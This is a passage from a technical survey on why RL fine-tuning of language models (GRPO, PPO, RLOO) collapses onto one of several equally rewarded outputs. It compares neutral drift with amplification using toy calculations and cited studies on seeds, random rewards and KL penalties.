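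Adam, the optimizer commonly used for language models, divides each parameter's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's typical size. In the toy policy, the leader's logit has larger gradients, so this division removes much of the leader's edge. With K = 8 and probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, the plain gradient moves the leader's logit 50% faster than the other output's. Adam moves it only about 8% faster if the advantage is roughly constant. For outputs drawn much less than once per group, Adam's step is roughly proportional to the square root of the probability, so the leader keeps more of its edge.

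This calculation probably overstates Adam's effect on a real network, where a single weight affects many outputs and dividing by its typical gradient rescales the updates to all of them together. Neither paper's derivation includes Adam or shared weights, so neither establishes how large λ is in a language model.

### How long a tie lasts

Batch size offers a way to tell the accounts apart. Let two correct outputs start tied, hold p at 0.5, and count the updates until the standard deviation of the gap across runs reaches 1. At a gap of 1, one output is 2.7 times as likely as the other. (In a toy policy, shifting the logits of all wrong outputs by the same amount after each update holds p fixed without touching the gap.)

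With η = 0.1, each update adds random noise with variance σ² = 0.005/K. If the average update is neutral, the variances simply add up, so the time is

T = 1/σ² = 200K.

Under amplification the gap also grows at the rate λ = 0.025, and the time is

T = log(1 + 2λ/σ²)/(2λ).

| Group size K | Updates under amplification | Updates under neutral drift |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 | 1,600 |
| 16 | 100 | 3,200 |
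| 64 | 130 | 12,800 |
| 256 | 160 | 51,200 |

Each doubling of the group size doubles the time under neutral drift but adds only about 14 updates under amplification. The noise is the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the average update. Halving the learning rate also distinguishes the two cases, quadrupling the time under neutral drift but only slightly more than doubling it under amplification.

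The absolute times apply only to this toy policy, but whenever a gap grows by a steady percentage, the time to collapse increases only logarithmically with group size. If p rises during training, the comparison is less clear, because the noise and the growth rate both fade and some runs may never reach a gap of 1.

### The runs in Appendix J

The toy runs in Appendix J of Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, described earlier, come close to this test because they compare batches of 16 and 64.

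With the smaller batch, the median GRPO run became fixed after about 4,700 updates. The runs stopped at 5,000 updates, so they show only that the larger batch delayed fixation by at least 6% relative to that median. Neutral drift predicts that fixation would take four times as long, or about 19,000 updates, while amplification in the toy calculation predicts a delay of slightly over 25%. Both predictions are consistent with the result, and running the larger batch for 20,000 updates would have helped to distinguish them.

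The published GRPO step, which lacks a source of noise, also removes wrong outputs quickly. Each update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^0.15, or about 1.16. After 100 updates the odds have grown by a factor of about three million, so almost every later batch would contain only correct outputs. GRPO's own noise would therefore have almost stopped long before the runs became fixed.

The appendix also describes a more faithful version, which samples groups of 8, 16 or 32 outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward and updates softmax logits. By the derivation above, its average update widens a gap while wrong outputs remain. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar tuned the softmax version's learning rate so that single steps resembled those of the replicator version, then compared the two using one shared seed. They describe the softmax version's steps as small and neutral.

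One seed is too few to establish whether the average update favours the leader. In the GRPO example with shares of 0.6 and 0.4, p = 0.5 and K = 8, an update widens the gap by about 0.01 on average, while chance typically moves it by about 0.025. Individual steps would therefore look neutral even if amplification decided the outcome. Repeating the same step from the same policy a few hundred times would reveal the average.

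The rapid collapse of the more faithful STaR version is ambiguous for a similar reason. This version updates on the first correct answer it draws, with no baseline. Once the wrong outputs are gone, its updates don't change the gap on average, but each one has the full noise of a single sample.

Fan and colleagues' classifier, described earlier, collapsed to one label within 500 steps at every group size they tried. This is easier to explain if collapse time grows logarithmically with group size than if it grows proportionally, provided the sizes covered a wide range. Plotting collapse time against group size would test this more directly, since the plot should be a straight line through the origin under neutral drift and a curve that soon flattens under amplification.

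## Whether an output that has become rare can return

In Lochab and colleagues' account, once the leader is far enough ahead, the other correct outputs become so rare that they stop appearing in the samples, and the collapse becomes "irreversible". If so, a run settles on its winner long before the alternatives have vanished.

### The sampling threshold

An output with probability π appears at least once in a group of K samples with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K, which is close to Kπ when π is far below 1/K. Lochab and colleagues treat 1/K as a sampling threshold, below which an output gets almost no direct push. For groups of eight the threshold is 12.5%, but the table shows no abrupt change there.

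| Probability of the output | Chance of appearing in a group of 8 | Average wait to appear | Average wait for a push, if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 2 groups | 25 groups |
| 1% | 7.7% | 13 groups | 190 groups |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 125 groups | 1,850 groups |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 1,250 groups | 18,400 groups |

The waits in the last column are longer because, at p = 0.99, most groups that include the rare output are entirely correct and so change nothing.

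All these waits are measured in groups drawn for a single prompt, and language-model training draws few groups per prompt. Lochab and colleagues trained their DeepSeek models with two passes over 10,000 problems, drawing eight samples per problem on each pass. An output with a probability of 0.1% would have a 1.6% chance of appearing among those 16 samples. In such training, an output that has become rare on one prompt will become more or less likely mostly because of updates made on other prompts.

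When a group doesn't contain the rare output, that output's logit doesn't change, but its probability can still rise or fall as other logits change. Lochab and colleagues say that its probability "can only decrease", since the other outputs gain at its expense. This is usually true late in training, but there are exceptions. Suppose y₁ has probability 0.3, one common wrong output has 0.6, and a group of eight contains y₁ three times and the wrong output five times. With η = 0.1 and the update averaged over the group, y₁'s logit rises by 0.048 and the wrong output's falls by the same amount. Because the wrong output started with more probability, it loses more than y₁ gains, and every output missing from the group, including a rare y₃, gains about 1.4% in relative terms. But y₁ gains 6.4%, so y₃ still falls further behind it.

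An all-correct or all-wrong group leaves y₃ unchanged. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates that 44% of groups of eight are all correct or all wrong, which closely matches logged training samples. The harm comes from mixed groups that miss the rare output. *F-GRPO* (2026) shows that in such groups the total probability of the missing correct outputs can fall while the total probability of all correct outputs rises, and that the risk is highest at intermediate group sizes. If p is 0.9 and the rare output has probability 0.01, 53% of groups of eight are mixed and miss it. This share rises to 70% for groups of 32, because fewer groups are all correct, and drops to 8% for groups of 256.

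### Why "irreversible" is too strong

A softmax gives every output a positive probability, however low its logit, so no finite number of updates can rule an output out. Mei and colleagues proved that a run trained with the sampled natural gradient can still end up drawing one output forever. For the plain gradient, *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that a softmax policy trained on single samples never ends up drawing one action forever, whatever its constant learning rate, but the theorem doesn't establish which other action keeps appearing.

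If a run of the toy GRPO policy drew only correct outputs from some point on, every advantage would be zero and the probabilities would stop changing. Each remaining output would then have a fixed positive probability, so it would eventually appear.

A rare output can reappear without recovering, however. Suppose an output has a probability of 0.1%, p is held at 0.5, and a leader has nearly all the correct mass. With η = 0.1 and K = 8, the gap between their logits widens by about 0.047 per update on average, so the trailing output's probability halves every 15 updates. At its present probability, it would take 125 groups on average to appear once. Because that probability keeps shrinking, there is about an 84% chance that it never appears again while these conditions last. One appearance wouldn't help much, since in a half-correct group it raises the output's logit by only 0.0125.

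As p approaches 1, all changes to the policy slow, including the decline in the rare output's probability. At p = 0.99, that probability takes about 270 updates to halve, and the halving time keeps growing. The rare output therefore remains at a low probability, and the policy barely changes.

Comebacks are also unlikely under neutral drift. An output's average share then stays constant, so its chance of ever climbing from share q to a higher share x is about q/x. An output with a 0.1% share has about a 0.2% chance of ever reaching half the correct mass. Seeing few comebacks from very low shares is therefore poor evidence for amplification, and comebacks from just below a threshold are more informative.

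Lochab and colleagues base their claim that a rare output can't return on a 300-step toy run in which the two trailing outputs had nearly disappeared by the end. That run is too short to support the claim, because the average wait for such an output to appear even once may be hundreds or thousands of groups. Elsewhere in the paper they write, more accurately, that "recovery becomes unlikely".

### A toy study of recovery

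Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026), in *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, measured how often recovery happens. Their policy samples from 300 response states, each with its own logit. Two groups of states, which they call modes, are correct and earn a reward of 1. Correct states start with a logit of 7 and the others at 2.

In the first experiment, the two modes had 20 states each, so they began exactly tied. Li and colleagues ran 50 trials with each of three group sizes, 8, 16 and 32. The modes drifted apart at all three sizes, generally further with smaller groups, but stayed tied in the noise-free limit.

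The starting logits put 96% of the probability on correct states, 48% on each of the two modes. At that point, 71% of groups of eight are all correct and produce no update, compared with 25% of groups of 32. Larger groups therefore produced more updates, but they still tended to leave the two modes' probabilities closer together.

In the second experiment, Li and colleagues called a mode under-sampled once a group contained less than one sample from it on average. They ran 900 trials and, once the first mode became under-sampled, tracked it for another 200 updates.

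| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Total | 900 |
| A mode became under-sampled within 1,000 updates | 832 (92%) |
| That mode returned to one expected sample within 200 updates | about 22 (2.6% of the 832) |

The two modes started equal in only some of these runs. The first mode always had 20 states, but the second had 20, 10 or 5. With 5 states and groups of eight, the second mode started at only 1.5 expected samples per group, so a small decline was enough to count as under-sampling. But unequal starts can't account for most of the result. If each setting had the same number of runs, 300 runs began with equal modes. Only 68 runs across all settings never crossed the under-sampling threshold, so at least 232 of those 300 did.

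All 900 runs also had a weak KL penalty (0.01 or 0.05) for moving away from the starting policy. This penalty favours the original ratio between the modes, so it should help a lost mode return. But its effect on an output's logit shrinks with the output's probability, just as the reward's does. If two outputs started equally likely and now have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, a penalty of 0.05 with η = 0.1 would by itself narrow their logit gap of 4.6 by about 0.09 in 200 updates. A 200-update window is therefore too short to tell whether the penalty would eventually restore the mode.

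The low recovery rate is evidence against neutral drift in this environment. A mode that has just crossed the threshold is normally close to it, and a random walk with no average direction would usually cross back within a few steps. But the median mode fell rapidly towards zero and stayed there. The paper doesn't give the toy environment's learning rate, so very large steps could instead have carried modes far past the threshold at once, though steady amplification seems the more likely explanation.

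Crossing the under-sampling line probably matters little in itself. In the equal-mode runs, every correct state began with a probability of 2.4%, or 0.19 expected samples per group of eight. Each state was therefore under-sampled from the first update, but the states of the winning mode still gained probability as a whole. An output is lost because it is much rarer than an equally rewarded rival, while low absolute probability mostly slows the process.

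### What could bring an output back

A higher reward is the clearest reason a rare output can return. In the toy model of *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025), a common but inferior action first gains probability and later loses it to a better action that started out rare, because the common action's advantage falls to zero first. Two equally rewarded outputs lose their advantages together, so the rare one cannot return this way unless the reward changes.

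In a language model, training on other prompts can also revive an output. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed problems that a model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary RLVR training, although other problems dropped out. No success in 256 attempts suggests a correct mass below about 1.2%, far under the threshold for a group of eight. This shows that neural networks can raise outputs they almost never sample, but those outputs were competing with wrong answers. A rare correct strategy competing with a common correct one has no such advantage on its own prompt. (Li and colleagues' remedy is to train on stored copies of solutions that have become less likely, so that they no longer depend on being drawn.)

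### Losing an output without losing the ability

A strategy can have a low probability because the model no longer chooses it or because the model can no longer carry it out. If only the first step has become unlikely, a change at that point in the text could bring back the whole strategy.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, separated the two with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution. They grouped solutions by their "entrance", meaning the first number and operation, such as "4 ×". The probability of solving a puzzle through a given entrance is then

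(chance of choosing the entrance) × (chance of finishing correctly from there).

During PPO training of Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose while the fraction of all listed solutions that appeared in 320 samples per puzzle fell. The same happened across public checkpoints of the model's instruction-tuned version, trained with GRPO.

| | PPO, step 50 | PPO, step 275 | GRPO, step 25 | GRPO, step 450 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
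| Single-attempt accuracy | 5.1% | 28.5% | 12.1% | 42.9% |
| Fraction of solutions found | 33.7% | 11.1% | 46.7% | 26.8% |

(The paper's text gives the PPO gain between these two steps as more than fiftyfold, but by its own figures the gain is less than sixfold.) Only part of the loss came from puzzles that the PPO model stopped solving. On the 58 puzzles it solved at both steps, the fraction found fell from 56% to 29%.

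Zhou and Li then wrote the entrance for the model and let it continue. The late PPO model completed a solution through the designated entrance 21.2% of the time, against 1.8% when it had to choose the entrance itself. For GRPO the figures were 18.8% and 10.4%. Some increase is automatic, because the model no longer has to choose the entrance. But the PPO model's 21.2% also exceeds both the 7% of possible continuations that reach the target and its own 11.3% at step 50, so its ability to finish from these entrances had improved while it was narrowing its choice among them.

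The most direct test used 28 entrances that the PPO model chose at least 5% of the time at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. When given these entrances, the step-275 model finished correctly 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the step-50 model. The interval around the 52.9% is wide, from 35% to 70%, but there is no sign that the model had lost the ability to finish from these entrances.

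Completion was only 8.7% for a broader set of 276 unchosen entrances on other puzzles. Zhou and Li didn't require these entrances to have been common earlier, so the low rate may reflect skills the model never had. On the 82 four-number puzzles in the main test, completion was 4.9%, which is low but above the 1.3% expected from blind continuation. "Open inside" describes entrances the model once used regularly better than it describes the rest.

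A model can retain some ability to solve a puzzle even when large samples contain no solution. The PPO model solved 33 puzzles at step 50 that it couldn't solve at step 275 in up to 2,048 attempts each. Zhou and Li took its failed attempts at 32 of these puzzles and inserted a workable entrance at the point where it would try again. The model then reached a solution through that entrance 17.6% of the time. However, it found some valid solution 11.7% of the time when it continued from the same point without an inserted entrance, so part of the recovery came from prolonging the attempt. At step 275 the model had also stopped giving readable answers to these puzzles, so its failures mix a formatting problem with the loss of solutions.

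The likelihood measurements also show that most of the change came at the start of the solutions. Zhou and Li scored the same 1,530 program-written solutions under the PPO model at steps 25 and 275. Between those steps, log-probability per token fell 16 times as much before the first operation as after it. The difference was smaller when added up over all tokens, with drops of 8.5 before the first operation and 3.1 after it, so the opening accounted for about three quarters of the total.

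These entrances were not equally good in the sense of the toy models. A correct solution earned the same reward whichever entrance it used, but some entrances led to correct solutions more often than others. The late GRPO model's overall success rate fell from 43.4% to 35.4% when it was given the designated entrance, which suggests that it did better with its own choices. In Zhou and Li's formula, the average push on an entrance is its probability times its success rate minus the average, so the push is zero when all entrances succeed equally often, as in the earlier calculation for tokens. Because the success rates differed here, some of the narrowing may be ordinary learning about which openings work. The PPO evidence also comes from one seed, with a single sample per prompt in each update and no KL penalty.

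Results were similar on longer mathematics problems. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, Zhou and Li collected opening calculations that the base model had used but the RLVR-trained version never produced in 64 samples. When they supplied those calculations, the trained model solved the problem 85% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 71% on the harder MATH500. A checker can verify only the final answer on these problems, so in some of the successes the model may have returned to its usual method after the supplied first step.

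## What trained neural networks show

The most direct way to test whether chance picks the winner in a language model would be to start many training runs from one checkpoint, change only the random seed, and record which strategy each run ends on. No published study appears to have done this. A few studies repeat a run with two or three seeds, but they report accuracy or the number of strategies, not which strategy won.

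A fall in pass@k doesn't show whether chance picked the winning output. Pass@k can fall because different outputs win in different runs, or because the base model's most likely output wins every time. Distinguishing the two requires training with several seeds and recording which strategy wins in each run. Three seeds would settle little, because if two strategies were equally likely to win, the same one would still win all three runs 25% of the time. With ten seeds, that would happen only 0.2% of the time.

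### Language models trained with several seeds

*WinDOM* (2026) comes close to the right design. It describes three GRPO runs that start from the same checkpoint and train a model to find items on a computer screen. The seed controlled the sampling noise, but also the choice and order of the 8,000 training prompts. Accuracy differed between seeds by at most 0.9 percentage points, but similar accuracy doesn't show whether the runs solved the task in the same way.

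In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), three GRPO runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached a pass@256 of 43.3%, 47.8% and 44.4% on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. These percentages fit a set of 90 problems, so the number solved differed by at most four between runs. Luck in the evaluation could explain this difference, because a model with a 1 in 256 chance of solving a problem fails in all 256 attempts 37% of the time.

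*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026), where "collapse" means a breakdown of training, reports that three seeds gave nearly indistinguishable reward and validation curves whenever training was stable. Its theory predicts that noise in stable runs of this length moves the model too little to bring it near the edge of the stable region. Such runs could still favour different strategies, because a reward curve doesn't show which of several equally rewarded outputs a model produces.

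Training runs with different seeds do learn the same strategy when one is better. In *Select and Improve*, the models learned to match forward and backward reasoning to the problems that suited them, and accuracy reached at least 95% in all three runs. The strategies were far from equally good, since a model that knew only forward reasoning solved nearly all the short problems of one type but only 60–65% of the other.

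Some winners are harder to explain by quality. Zhao and colleagues found that a 150-million-parameter model settled on TinyGSM's code format, while a one-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same data settled on prose. Prose was the larger model's least common format at the start, and it was less accurate than the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to answer correctly in prose. Running several seeds at each size would show how consistently models of that size settle on the same format.

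The clearest evidence of seed dependence comes from *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), which compares two GRPO runs of a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on only 4 billion tokens. Their training rewards were almost identical, but one run improved substantially on GSM8K, while the other barely improved in pass@1 and got worse in pass@32. On held-out problems, the weaker run earned only the 10% of the reward given for correct formatting. The seed dependence had disappeared by the 10-billion-token checkpoint.

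The two runs' equal training reward and different behaviour elsewhere are consistent with an arbitrary choice between solutions. But the weaker run may also have memorised more of its training answers. The comparison covers only two runs and doesn't identify what each had learned.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning, where models learn from given answers. It took seven models that differed only in their pretraining seed and fine-tuned each with 14 data orders. The data order mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for models on the borderline between generalising and failing to generalise. Similarly, in the earlier calculation for reinforcement learning, noise decides the winner only if the starting gap is small.

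### Conventions in cooperative games

It is well established that neural networks trained on cooperative games can settle arbitrarily on one of several equally good outputs. In these games, formally called decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes (Dec-POMDPs), several agents share one reward, and each sees only part of the situation. Agents usually learn by self-play, which means they train together. Researchers can then pair agents from different training runs, which is called cross-play.

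*High entropy leads to symmetry equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. If both choose the first action or both choose the second, each gets 2 points. If one chooses the first and the other the second, each loses 2. If either chooses the third, each gets 1. Self-play can settle on the first action or the second, and both conventions score 2. In cross-play between many runs, half the pairs get 2 and half get −2, for an average of 0. Players who always chose the third action would get 1 with any partner.

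The same thing happens in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give one another hints. The table shows average scores out of 25 for two-player games, with four seeds per setting. The agents were trained with a form of PPO with an entropy bonus. The second column shows how much the advantages depended on actual game outcomes rather than a second network's estimates.

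| Entropy bonus | Weight on actual outcomes | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 24.43 | 5.58 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 24.43 | 7.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 24.16 | 22.13 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 24.18 | 22.78 |
| 0.05 | 0.9 | 24.47 | 24.48 |
| 0.10 | 0.9 | 24.14 | 24.13 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 10.07 | 10.07 |

In the first row, agents play almost perfectly with their training partners but very badly with agents trained from other seeds. Self-play scores don't show this failure, just as average reward doesn't show which correct output has won.

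Factors other than sampling noise could also determine the winner. Forkel and colleagues point out that errors in the second network's estimates can favour one convention over another, which may be why the second column matters so much. The agents also start from random weights, so changing the seed normally changes the starting policy as well as the samples. These results therefore show that the winner can be arbitrary, but not that early batches determined it.

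A lead also has a stronger effect in these games than with a fixed checker. In the three-action game, if a player's partner chooses the first action with probability a and the second with probability b, the first action earns the player 4(a − b) points more on average than the second. So once a convention is ahead, following it earns a higher reward. With a fixed checker, two correct answers to a mathematics problem earn the same reward, however common either becomes.

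The idea of training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions goes back to *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020). The method randomly relabels equivalent actions for each agent during training. In the three-action game, a player who always chooses the first action would then meet a partner who chooses the second action half the time. That player would average 0, so the third action becomes the best choice. The method requires a list of the game's symmetries in advance.

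Forkel and colleagues prove that a strong enough entropy bonus produces agreement without such a list. For softmax policies with separate logits, training then converges to the same policy from any starting point, even with noisy gradients, as long as the step sizes shrink suitably, and this policy treats equivalent actions alike. The bonus pulls the gap between two actions back towards zero, and once this pull outweighs the extra reward for being ahead, neither convention can take over.

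In the three-action game, the threshold is an entropy coefficient of about 1.1. At that value, each player chooses the first two actions 27% of the time each and the third 45% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. Forkel and colleagues then make each agent always choose its most probable action, which raises the score to 1. In Hanabi, this method gave the best cross-play scores reported at the time.

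Agreement can also come with much lower scores, as the last row of the table shows. Suppose a game pays 3 points if both players choose the first action or both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third, and nothing otherwise. High entropy makes the first two actions equally likely and the third less likely. The players then match only half the time and average 1.5 points, although always choosing the third action would earn them 2. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, the seeds agreed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

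### Training on random rewards

In random-reward training, a coin flip decides each answer's reward, whether the answer is right or wrong. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the true gradient is zero. Only noise or a bias in the algorithm can change the policy.

For the toy policy with one gradient step per batch, coin-flip rewards add only noise to the gaps. Each sample's advantage averages zero regardless of the output, so no gap changes on average. With a real checker, the noise fades as the wrong outputs disappear. Coin flips keep producing groups with mixed rewards, so their noise weakens only when one output has almost all the probability.

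Interest in this kind of training began with a surprising 2025 result by Shao and colleagues. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable reward signals, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 test by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues suggested that GRPO's clipping favours behaviour that is already common. With the usual limit of 20%, an answer with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping removes the gradient that raises it, whereas an answer with probability 0.9 can't reach its limit, which would be 1.08. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the favoured behaviour would be code-style reasoning.

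Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues for a third explanation, that the clipping bias is too small to matter and stronger models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by a coin flip.

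In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with different algorithms. Accuracy stayed flat under RLOO and REBEL, which closely follow the policy gradient or the natural gradient. It changed considerably under PPO and GRPO, and GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another.

The RLOO result is evidence against a large role for sampling noise in those runs. RLOO's updates are noisy too, so if noise alone could move the model far, individual RLOO runs should also have moved far. The two GRPO seeds gave opposite results, so the algorithm's bias is unlikely to strengthen the same useful behavior every time, although two seeds are few.

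Oertell and colleagues then tested GRPO on two options that were equally good on average. It favoured whichever was more likely at the start, whereas the plain policy gradient showed no such bias. The mechanism that Lochab and colleagues describe can't explain this, because it requires a worse option. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain it either, because the advantages still average zero. Clipping is therefore the most likely cause, so GRPO with several gradient steps per batch may have a second source of amplification that remains when every output is correct.

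In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used more seeds to train checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B on generated arithmetic problems with random rewards. One checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy. After 500 steps, four of its eight runs had reached between 59% and 77.5%, and the overall average implies that the other four averaged roughly 8–17%, about where they had started. This is the most striking split between seeds in a language model so far, but the runs differed in accuracy, not in a choice between correct strategies.

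The average gain of 26.8 points at this checkpoint was the largest among twelve checkpoints from the same phase of pretraining. The lowest average was a loss of 11.8 points. Its results are therefore weak evidence that random rewards generally help, but they show how much the outcome can vary from one starting policy.

Mao and colleagues also separated the effect of the starting policy from that of the samples. They trained two neighbouring checkpoints on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. But a single run of the later checkpoint, which rose from 13.5% to 80%, accounts for 4.2 of the 4.5 points. So the starting policy made a large jump possible, but chance determined which run made it.

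The prompts also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction may have led the model to produce mathematical reasoning that the random rewards could reinforce. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the gains may be superficial, for instance if the model only learned to produce its answers more reliably.

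### How a chance lead spreads between prompts

The split in Mao and colleagues' runs also shows that prompts do not change independently. The runs' scores are all multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 200 problems. If chance had acted separately on each problem, accuracy would typically have varied between seeds by at most about 3.5 points. The test problems were not used in training, so the large differences must have come from changes to weights that all the problems share.

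Coupling between prompts can make the effect of chance easier to see. Suppose a thousand prompts each offer a choice between code and prose, and both are equally good and equally likely. If every prompt had its own logits, chance would pick a winner for each one separately, so every run would end with code on about half the prompts and the runs would look alike overall. If one shared preference controlled all the prompts, a small excess of rewarded code in an early batch would make code more likely on every prompt. Each run would end mostly on one format, which could differ between seeds.

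The same coupling helps an output that starts ahead on all the prompts. If each update averages over several prompts with one shared preference, the lead grows at the same rate, but the noise partly cancels. Averaging over eight prompts with groups of eight has the same effect as using a single group of 64. In the earlier example with a head start of 1.1 to 1, this cuts the other output's chance of winning from 20% to 1%. With 512 prompts per batch, even a head start of 1.01 to 1 leaves the other output only about a 2% chance.

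So when many prompts share a habit, chance can decide it only if it starts extremely close to a tie. Choices specific to one prompt get less of this averaging, so chance can decide them even when they start further from a tie. Real networks fall between these extremes, because related prompts share more than unrelated ones.

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found evidence of coupling in language models. They trained Llama and Qwen models with GRPO and counted the distinct final answers to each training question. Questions a model had never solved contributed no reward gradient of their own. Yet the trained models gave fewer distinct answers to the questions they hadn't solved than the base models gave to the questions they hadn't solved, over the same number of samples.

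Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones. The two sets of unsolved questions differed, which complicates the comparison. But the trained models also solved fewer training questions in total than the base model did with the same number of samples. If questions were independent, this should not happen, because a model would keep its original chance of solving each question until it first succeeded on that question. These results show that the loss of diversity spreads between questions, but not that a chance winner on one question becomes the winner on another.

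Fan and colleagues tried to separate sampling noise from this kind of spread. They trained the small classifier described earlier only on Persian cats, and it settled at random on "Cat" or "Persian". During this training it also became worse at recognising Siamese cats, and the decline was faster when the two breeds had more similar features.

The features indicate how strongly Persian and Siamese inputs were coupled. If the classifier's logits are linear in the features, changing a label's logit on Persian inputs changes its logit on Siamese inputs by 72% as much in the most similar setting and 58% as much in the least similar. Larger groups also sped up the decline, but slowed the collapse on Persian inputs.

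However, the Siamese result could have occurred even if a chance win doesn't spread. "Siamese" is a wrong answer for a Persian cat, so training pushed that label down whichever correct label won. A more specific test would check whether the classifier calls Siamese cats "Cat" more often in runs that ended on "Cat" than in runs that ended on "Persian", as it should if a chance win spreads.

Fan and colleagues also found that momentum and AdamW, a common version of the Adam optimizer, usually made the collapse faster, although the earlier calculation suggested Adam would reduce the leader's edge. Adam also enlarges small gradients, so it may keep updates large after most wrong outputs have disappeared, when plain gradient updates would be close to zero.

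## Which changes to training keep equally good outputs alive

Near a tie, one update turns the gap g into (1 + λ)g plus noise. A change to training can help by reducing the noise, by making λ zero or negative, or by restoring probability to outputs that training has nearly eliminated. Reducing the noise is enough to protect a tie for a long time if ties break through neutral drift (λ = 0), but if they break through amplification (λ > 0), a remedy has to change the average update.

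### Larger groups and smaller steps

The gap that noise creates between equally good outputs depends on η/K, so doubling the group size K shrinks it as much as halving the step size η. Both changes also take the same compute, because doubling K doubles the samples per update and halving η doubles the number of updates needed.

Neither change affects how much a gap grows while accuracy rises. In the running example, a small gap grows about 53-fold as p goes from 0.15 to 0.95. For the final gap to be typically 0.5, which makes one output 1.6 times as likely as another, noise can contribute a gap of only about 0.01 before that growth. With η = 0.1, this requires groups of about 2,000 samples. If the base model already prefers one output, larger groups only make that output more certain to win.

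### A KL penalty toward the starting policy

Many training recipes subtract from the reward β times the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. In theory, the best policy is then proportional to (starting probability) × exp(reward/β), so equally rewarded outputs keep their starting ratios, however small the positive β. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that as β shrinks to zero, this optimum approaches the starting policy with the wrong outputs removed.

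But amplification can break the tie long before training reaches the optimum. To see how strong the penalty must be, let ℓ be the logarithm of an output's current probability divided by its starting probability. On average, the penalty changes the logit of output i by −ηβπ_i(ℓ_i − ℓ̄), where ℓ̄ is the policy's average of ℓ. Suppose two correct outputs started tied, each now has a probability near p/m, and the policy has not moved far. Their values of ℓ differ by g, so the penalty narrows the gap by ηβpg/m per update. GRPO's average update widens it by η√(p(1 − p))g/m. The tie therefore holds only if

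β > √((1 − p)/p).

Later in training, all the correct outputs are more probable than they were at the start. The penalty on this increase weakens the amplification, which lowers the threshold by a factor of 1 + (1 − p)L, where L is the increase in the log-odds of a correct answer since the start. The last column of the table includes this effect for the running example.

| Correct mass p | β needed, policy near its start | β needed, run that began at p = 0.15 |
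|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Typical penalties are much weaker than this. Li and colleagues used 0.01 and 0.05 in their toy study of recovery, where equal modes started with a combined probability of 0.96 and the threshold was 0.20. A penalty of 0.05 protects a tie only once p exceeds about 0.9975, and a penalty of 0.01 only above 0.9999. Their language-model runs used 0.001. (Coefficients in language models aren't strictly comparable, because training applies the penalty token by token and through shared weights.)

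The toy result also helps distinguish between the accounts. If the average update were neutral, any positive β would pull the gap back towards zero, and its standard deviation would settle at √(η(1 − p)/(Kβp)). With η = 0.1, K = 8 and p = 0.96, this is 0.10 for the stronger penalty and 0.23 for the weaker one. Both are far below 1.9, the gap at which one of two equal modes would fall below one expected sample per group. Yet a mode fell below that level in 92% of the runs. Unless the steps were far larger than η = 0.1, the average update must have widened the gap.

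A single fixed β can't both protect a tie from the start and allow high accuracy. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the threshold is 1 − p, or 0.85 at the start of the running example. By Dymetman's formula for the accuracy of the optimal policy, β = 0.85 would allow only 36% accuracy, and 90% would require a β of about 0.25. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that under exact gradient ascent from the reference policy, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the starting accuracy. In the running example, a complete collapse onto y₁ has a divergence of log 20, about 3.0, so this limit rules it out only if β is above 0.28.

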